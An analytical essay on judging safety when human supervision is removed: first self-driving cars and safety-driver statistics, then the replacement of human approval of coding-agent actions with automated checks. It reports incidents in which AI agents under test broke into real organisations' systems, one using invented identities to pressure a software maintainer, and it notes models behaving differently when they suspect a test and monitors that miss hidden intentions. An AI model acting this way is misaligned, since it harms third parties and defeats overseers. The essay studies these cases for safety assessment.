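A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car, watches the road while the software drives, and takes over if something goes wrong. Companies also employ remote staff, who see through the car's cameras over a mobile connection. They mostly guide a car that has stopped or slowed down and sent a request for help, for example by telling it whether it may drive around a parked lorry. Because the connection has a delay and each worker covers several cars, they can rarely prevent a collision that develops in two seconds.

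Automated vehicles still have some human supervision after the safety driver is removed. The chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' automated taxi company, said in 2023 that its cars received help from remote workers 2% to 4% of the time. The incident record of driverless cars reflects this help, so it cannot by itself justify giving each remote worker more cars to watch.

A test record made with a safety driver leaves out the crashes the driver prevented, just as an airline's record leaves out those a second pilot prevented. Drivers may also take over early near roadworks or in heavy rain, so the software does little driving in the hardest conditions.

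How much a safety driver contributes depends on their attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a video on a phone.

### Counting and replaying takeovers

California requires companies that test automated cars to report takeovers, also called disengagements. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) distinguish takeovers the car requests, because it has detected a fault or danger, from those the driver starts. They warn against using takeovers per mile to measure safety. Some drivers take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car at an unfamiliar junction. The count also leaves out dangers that neither the driver nor the car noticed and that, by luck, caused no harm.

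Better software can also make drivers less attentive. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations in a million miles, and drivers take over in 90 of them. A new version gets into only 80, but drivers trust it more and take over in 56. Takeovers have fallen by 38%, while dangerous situations that nobody caught have risen from 10 to 24. Companies also have a reason to discourage takeovers if regulators or journalists judge them by their takeover counts.

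Replay gives a better estimate of what the safety driver prevented. Engineers take the sensor data from just before a takeover, simulate what the software would have done next and how other road users would have reacted, and count the collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., Waymo, 2020) applies this method to 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all driven with a safety driver. It reports 18 actual collisions or minor contacts and another 29 in simulation. The rate is 3.0 per million miles for actual contacts alone and 7.7 with the simulated ones included. On these figures, the safety drivers prevented about 62% of contacts, a rare published estimate of a catch fraction. If other drivers brake later in reality than in the simulation, the true number of prevented contacts is higher.

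The same difficulty applies to automatic safety monitors, which check the driving software and can make the car brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain how to judge a monitor's decisions. If the monitor allows a manoeuvre, later sensor data usually show whether that was safe. If it makes the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In the paper's invented log, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers.

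Many real logs would record only that there were four failures, not what kind each was. Salako and Muhammad calculate how much this missing detail matters to an assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference and wants 95% confidence in the monitor. It makes no difference until the first failure. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know what kind it was can regain 95% confidence if enough correct decisions follow, but an assessor who knows that the monitor missed a danger may never regain it.

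This happens because the assessor's starting beliefs may allow a good monitor to make only false alarms. In the worst case, the assessor must then conclude from a single missed danger that the monitor is not good, however well it performs afterwards. Given evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of error, the assessor can regain confidence in the monitor, but in one example this takes about 1,000 times as many correct decisions as one would estimate from the less detailed log. These are worst cases for extremely low error rates, and the paper does not convert them into crashes per mile. Still, a company that already reviews its takeovers can record the type of failure with little extra effort.

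### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

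Evidence about the design can change this figure. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how many miles without a death an assessor needs. An assessor who is already 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

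A single company has now driven far enough for RAND's test. Waymo says that it drives over 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million driverless miles in early July 2026 and 325 million by early October. The industry's total is higher, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body that American car insurers fund.)

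### Which outcomes have enough data

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The 95% interval for the serious-injury figure was wide, from roughly 40% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes.

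Waymo has since applied the same methods to 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026. It counts every crash of a given kind that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

| Crashes up to March 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
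|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% (82% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% (77% to 86%) |
| Any injury | 863 | 156 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 81 | 6 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Cyclist injured | 56 | 9 | 84% (69% to 93%) |
| Motorcyclist injured | 38 | 6 | 84% (66% to 94%) |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of these differences. Any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark.

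There is too little data on deaths alone, as Clubic also notes. At RAND's national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in that distance. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. *Data*, a newspaper article, reports from federal records that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was fatally struck by another car, whose driver fled.

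With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09. With no further deaths, Waymo would need a total of about 580 million miles to bring the bound down to the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, that would take until about the end of 2027.

This comparison is still rough because RAND's rate includes motorways and country roads and counts each death once, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars. The human rate would be higher if it were counted the same way as Waymo's. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo car's fault, but an analyst who excludes them must also exclude similar crashes from the human figures.

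### Whether the human benchmark is fair

People don't report every crash to the police, but federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%.

Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. This produces a high human benchmark in San Francisco, 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.03 in Phoenix. But Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.70, so even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have about 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

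Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that it is too easy to beat an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles answers much of this. Compared with people driving the newest cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). (Waymo carried out that study with the insurer Swiss Re.)

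Another problem is that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, so Waymo would have somewhat fewer injury crashes than human drivers even if it drove no better. However, airbag deployments depend less on who is aboard, and they fell by about as much as injuries.

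The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, and it doesn't cover freeways or snow. But none of these limitations seems large enough to explain a fivefold difference. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) that Waymo now drives enough miles for direct comparisons with human crash rates.

IIHS did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the federal reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes. Results varied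 by city, with 71% to 76% fewer crashes in Los Angeles and Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

The 68% reduction depends partly on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 37%. But many people don't report crashes they should, so the recorded human crash rate is probably too low.

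All these studies compare the driverless car with an ordinary driver. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to let Waymo replace ordinary taxi trips, but it doesn't show whether removing the safety driver made the automated car less safe. The "as safe or safer" test for train crews requires that kind of before-and-after comparison. IIHS found another 25 reportable Waymo crashes during supervised driving, but companies don't have to report how many miles they drive with a supervisor, so there is no supervised crash rate to compare with the driverless one.

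A safety driver might still prevent some of the remaining crashes. Suppose a driver would have prevented 20% of Waymo's 156 injury crashes, or one crash per 7 million miles. At an average of 15 mph, 7 million miles takes about 470,000 hours, so preventing one crash would cost about $14 million at $30 an hour. Most of these crashes cause only minor injuries, so the money would probably prevent more harm elsewhere. The same calculation could favour keeping the driver in a new car that has one preventable injury crash every 50,000 miles, because preventing each crash would cost only about $100,000.

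### How Waymo, Cruise and Tesla removed the driver

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Before the Phoenix launch, it had the replayed test miles described above but few driverless miles. Waymo (2023) reported two crashes that drivers would typically report to the police in its first million driverless miles. That gives an upper bound of 6.3 per million miles, higher than the human rate IIHS later calculated. The company also cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance. Its early case therefore relied on simulation, testing and gradual expansion, and was confirmed by the driverless record only later.

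Crash counts also did not reveal a dangerous fault in Waymo's cars, which were illegally passing stopped school buses. The Austin school district reported about 20 cases in late 2025, some of them after a software update meant to prevent this. Bus cameras had recorded the violations. No child was hurt, so Austin's crash record still looked very good. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to correct the fault.

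Cruise also expanded after supervised testing, and opened its driverless taxis to the public in San Francisco in 2022. In 2023 it reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had fewer than half as many collisions as human drivers. But a million miles is too few to reveal rarer dangers.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A safety driver might not have avoided the impact, but would probably have kept the taxi still afterwards.

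Later that month California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. IIHS counted 50 reportable Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024, but it could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

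Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it started offering some rides without one. Its case for doing so rests largely on the huge distances its customers have driven with its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. Tesla publishes crash rates for these cars and compares them with national averages, but the customers have to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the rates don't show how often the software alone would crash. Customers may not prevent many crashes, since the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much. Tesla would need to publish its driverless mileage and crashes for others to find out how often the software crashes without supervision.

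Waymo's results don't show that every company can safely remove the driver after similar testing. Drawing that conclusion from Waymo alone would mean choosing which company to consider after seeing its results.

### Miles from other cities and older software

Waymo's mileage goes back to 2019 and covers many software versions, five metropolitan areas and more than one car model. Most of it would be irrelevant to a car in service today if only identical cars in identical conditions counted. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is about that strict with "proven in use" claims, which rely on a system's past operation. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue that this strictness discards useful evidence, since a small change rarely makes a system much more dangerous.

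When the location or software changes, how much a car's earlier driving record counts depends on how sure the assessor is that the change did not make the car less safe. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that it will be at least as safe as human drivers in City B. The calculation is the same if A and B are old and new versions of the software.

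| Belief that B is no more dangerous than A | Further miles without a death needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is strange, because 69 million miles were enough in City A. The assessor there started out 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers. The calculation for City B leaves out that belief and includes only the weaker one that the car is probably at least as safe in B as in A. An assessor who has good evidence about how the car will perform in B should use that evidence too.

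A longer record in City A doesn't always help show that the car is safe in City B. After a very long run without deaths, the assessor becomes nearly certain that the car is safe in A. But the assessor's stated beliefs still allow for a car that is almost perfect in A and dangerous in B, and in the worst case this possibility becomes more likely as the clean record grows. The assessor then needs evidence that the two cities are alike in the things that cause accidents.

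Salako and colleagues suggest several reasons to think B is no worse. The developer may have fixed known faults, although fixes sometimes introduce new ones. It may have tested the car in harder conditions than the car will meet. Or it may have added an independent monitor that can bring the car to a safe stop, so that the new version should fail only where the old one would have failed too. This last argument is strong for a nuclear reactor, which can usually shut down safely, but weaker for a car, because another vehicle may hit it from behind if it stops unnecessarily.

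Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.57 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.93 in Atlanta, while the human benchmark ranges from 2.03 to 7.25. This is some direct evidence that its safety carries over quite well between cities, but these cities have little snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. *Data* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Tens of millions of miles on city streets had not shown whether the cars were ready for these sites.

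Waymo's fleet is now large enough to quickly produce a separate record for new software. At 4 million miles a week and 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, it should have about 11 such crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 23, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance at the old rate. The rate fell slightly, to about 0.68, when Waymo added the 50 million miles from spring 2026, judging by the figures in Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

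Deaths are too rare for four weeks of driving to show how often a new software version causes them. Even at the death rate RAND gives for human drivers, we would expect only 0.17 deaths in four weeks of Waymo's driving, so an assessor still has to use miles from older software and explain why the changes since then did no harm. A company with 50 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would need more than six years to match the distance Waymo covers in a month. It would have to rely on older versions even to estimate its rate of injury crashes.

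## Reducing human approval of AI agents' actions

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a person's computer. Many stop before a risky step and wait for the user to approve it. Users approve nearly every request, and the record usually shows no harm, so people can argue that the approvals achieve nothing, much as they argue about the second pilot during cruise. They then remove the approval step or let software make the decision.

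In 2026, two American AI developers shifted approval of agents' actions from users to automated checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions of its coding agent would use an automated check by default on most subscription plans. The check, an AI model, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and lets the rest run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

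OpenAI had released a similar option for its agent, Codex, in April. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where its commands can do little damage, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, Codex would have had to interrupt a person for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

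Both companies tested their checks on dangerous actions rather than relying only on a lack of recorded harm. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI's ordinary internal traffic contains too few examples of rare dangers to measure safety.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Either rate could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, or that users approve requests without reading them.

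A user who reads requests carefully and one who reads nothing can have almost the same approval rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous request, and also 3% of the harmless ones because they would waste time, approves 96.9% of requests. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random approves 97.0%, including 97% of the dangerous ones.

Users do push back on some of what Claude Code proposes, rejecting 39% of its plans for whole pieces of work. But they may reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous command.

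Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands, using the method suggested earlier for pilots in a simulator. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

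This is strong evidence that approval by tired or indifferent people has a low catch fraction. It's weaker evidence about a developer working on a program that customers depend on. The testers were probably less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

OpenAI's main approval figure has a related weakness. Its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox in a sample that users had already approved. If those users weren't paying attention, the figure measures how often the software agrees with careless approvals. The figure can only measure convenience, which is how Trębacz and colleagues present it.

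### From 10,000 actions to a million a day

If an agent has taken 10,000 actions with no recorded harm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful actions. For one user who runs a few hundred actions a day, that allows less than one harmful action a day. If the developer then stops requiring approval for all its customers, who together run a million actions a day, the same bound allows 300 harmful actions a day, or 1,000 if people notice and record only 30% of them.

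The bound is also higher for whole tasks than for single actions. An agent that takes 200 actions to finish a task, each with a 3 in 10,000 chance of harm, would do something harmful in about 6% of tasks.

More actions soon fix part of this problem. At this scale, the developer needs three days of operation, or three million actions, without harm to bring the bound down to one harmful action a day. A small railroad might need decades for a comparable trial. To show that a disaster happens less than once per billion actions, the developer would need about eight years without one, but for ordinary mishaps the amount of exposure rarely limits the evidence about a popular agent. The harder problem is whether anyone would know about the harm after three days.

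### Incidents that took months to surface

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat. Other developers then learned of several older incidents by searching their own logs or hearing from their testing partners.

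| | Anthropic's security tests | OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | Google's Gemini test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | From April 2026 | 18 June | May |
| Developer learns of it | 23–24 July | Mid-August | July |
| Developer notifies those affected | 27 July | 10 September | Date not published |
| Public learns of it | 30 July | 23 September | 18 September |

These agents were all in training or tests, with no customer approving each step, and some lacked the safeguards that developers add for public use. The cases therefore don't show how often agents do harm in ordinary use, but they do show how long an incident can go unrecorded.

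Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after reading about Hugging Face. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during what was supposed to be a closed exercise. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed.

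The day before the review, the record contained no such incident, so applying the rule of three to those runs would have given an upper bound of 2.1 per 100,000 runs. The review found 4.3 per 100,000. The calculation would have been correct, but the bound would have been about half the rate the review found, because the probability of recording such an incident had been zero.

An experimental OpenAI model with the harmless task of researching public spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on an Australian government site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its review found the activity in mid-August and has found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal,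 Says Report* says that OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox 12 weeks after the breach. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an investigation will examine why. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

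Google's delay had more to do with what it considered reportable. Its AI model, Gemini, accessed the systems of three real companies in May and, according to Google, stopped by itself each time. The firm that ran the test told Google at the end of July. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure because the model's safety mechanisms had worked in the end. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them (The Brussels Times, *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). A company may reasonably classify a stopped intrusion as a near miss, but anyone counting public disclosures in August would have recorded zero for Google, the same as for a company whose models had never left a test environment.

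Anthropic had transcripts all along that were detailed enough to reconstruct each incident. The delay occurred because nobody had searched them for this kind of event. If an operator says it logs everything, an assessor should therefore ask who reads the logs and how soon.

Late discovery also makes a new deployment look safest at the start. If an agent causes ten incidents a month and each takes three months to discover, the record after three months is empty, although 30 incidents have happened. After six months it contains 30 of the 60. An operator that used the first three months to decide whether to reduce human approval would see an empty record, however many incidents the agent had caused.

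### The British test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found its own incident much faster. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. On the 28th, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovery. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who maintained it.

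AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 7% of runs for them as a group.

The 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave at work. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, though agents also went out of bounds in runs with sound instructions. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a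 single sustained line of activity, so the evidence is closer to a few incidents than to 19.

The figure shows that agents can behave this way without being asked to. It also shows how a judgement about risk can go out of date. Years of uneventful tests with weaker agents were a poor guide to how this one would behave. AISI had accepted open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

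Human approval worked in the most serious case, where the project's maintainer refused the malicious code despite the pressure. The maintainer was examining one odd contribution to a project they were responsible for, rather than working through dozens of requests in an afternoon, so the refusal does not contradict the poor results of Anthropic's testers. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

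### How agents differ from crews and machines

Incident records lose relevance faster for AI agents than for pilots and train drivers, because developers replace the model inside an agent several times a year. Anthropic's three incidents each involved a different model. The oldest, Opus 4.7, kept going after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Anthropic thinks this may reflect progress but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. If newer models do behave better, an old record makes them look worse than they are. The AISI case suggests that an old record could also make newer models look safer than they are, because a more capable model can do damage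 that its predecessors could not.

Copies of one model also tend to share its faults. Engineers have different habits, so others usually don't repeat one engineer's mistake. In Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, and none stopped after recognising that it was real. One fault can also affect two developers' records at once. The same testing firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's and Google's models reached real companies, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that the models had internet access by mistake.

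A large number of tests is less informative if a model tends to respond to similar tests in the same way. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to try 72 ways of hijacking an agent through instructions hidden in web pages or files, ten times each. With the automated check running, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate for each model would be 0.4%. If a model always responds to the same trick in the same way, there were only 72 independent tests, and the bound is about 4%. The test also shows little about how much the check helped, because without it the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

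People also give agents new kinds of work, and removing approval encourages this. An agent that has spent a year editing files under supervision has no record of managing a company's servers overnight. Anthropic says its automated check makes it practical to leave an agent running for hours, and that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. If the number of actions rises by a quarter, the harm per action has to fall by a fifth to keep total harm the same.

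The last difference is that an AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested, whereas a locomotive alerter responds the same way to a staged collapse as to a real one. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested models for covert rule-breaking and found that they misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned a test. Models may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests.

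Anthropic's incidents show the opposite error, in which a model mistakes a real situation for a test. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Mythos 5, for example, carried out a plan that it had earlier noted would be wrong on the real internet. Because a model that makes this mistake may do things it would otherwise avoid, an assessor who knows that a model can recognise tests still doesn't know in which direction to correct the results.

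### The case for fewer approvals

Supporters of automation can accept most of this and still argue that human approval is worse. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those 116. Keeping the testers as a second safeguard would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6% but interrupted them for every request, which is a strong argument for removing approvers like these.

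Approval requests also drive people to switch off protection. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. For these people, an automated check adds supervision. But Anthropic's new default does not apply to anyone who has chosen a different setting, so it mainly affects people who were still answering requests.

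A person might also review each request more carefully if there were fewer of them. The volunteers who searched for tools in cluttered images missed far fewer when the tools were common. A person who sees three doubtful requests instead of 720 mostly harmless ones has more time for each and more reason to expect a problem. But the person would never see an action that the check wrongly approved.

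People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Counting only approvals would understate how closely these users supervise the agent.

How well the checks perform depends heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports by far the worst result, from a separate stress test that used deliberately ambiguous situations.

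| Test | Dangerous actions that the check missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI: artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 9.7% |
| Anthropic: 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 17% |
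| Machine Heart: 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

These tests used different versions of the checks, and people may disagree about which ambiguous cases are dangerous. Still, an operator can't apply one catch rate from the table to its own work. The 17% is probably the most relevant to everyday use, though with only 52 cases the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. It may also be too low, since the set included a case only if an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

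Anthropic aimed to show that its check was "as safe or safer" than an average user clicking through requests. American railroads have to meet a test with almost the same wording, but in their case the regulator chose the comparison. Anthropic has good evidence that its check meets this standard, but in an earlier post it called the check "arguably a regression" compared with someone who reads every request carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

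### Evidence that would justify removing the approver

An operator considering the change can measure what fraction of dangerous commands its approvers catch by repeating the planted-command experiment with its own staff, on their usual work and with their prior agreement. The planted commands should include ambiguous ones, and the operator should run the same set through the automated check. If the staff catch 15% and the check catches 85%, removing routine approval will probably make the work safer. If a small, careful team catches 95%, replacing its approval with the same check would triple the number of dangerous actions that get through.

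Refusals can also be used to estimate how much harm human approvers prevent. Pilots complain that nobody collects data on the errors they prevent, but an agent's software can log every refusal automatically. If people answer a million requests a day and refuse 3%, the software logs 30,000 refusals a day. Reviewers could examine a random 1,000 of them and judge how many of the refused actions would have caused serious harm. If they find five, the approvers are preventing about 150 such actions a day, and a replacement has to stop at least as many. If they find none, the 95% upper bound is about 90 a day.

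Comparing harm in real sessions is harder. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures leave out sessions that weren't flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, the harmful sessions found would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have done different work, just as one-person trains may run on easier lines.

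A developer could remove both problems by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and searching all their sessions for harm in the same way. If manual approval leads to serious harm in one session in 10,000 and the check halves that rate, about 500,000 sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. No railroad could run such an experiment on collisions, but the developer of a popular coding agent might collect that many sessions fairly quickly.

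The developer would have to wait before counting incidents, because those in 2026 took two to three months to surface and a count on the last day of the trial could miss most of the harm. Someone outside the team that built the agent should search a random sample of logs, including sessions in which nobody complained. Automated monitoring can speed this up, as AISI's alert did, but it must itself be tested with planted cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer is shown only requests to leave the sandbox and would not reliably catch a model that was hiding its intentions.

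If the results are good, the operator can reduce approval in stages, as in the railway procedure, beginning with actions it can undo, such as deleting a temporary file on one computer. The operator should repeat the planted tests on any new model before giving it its predecessor's permissions.
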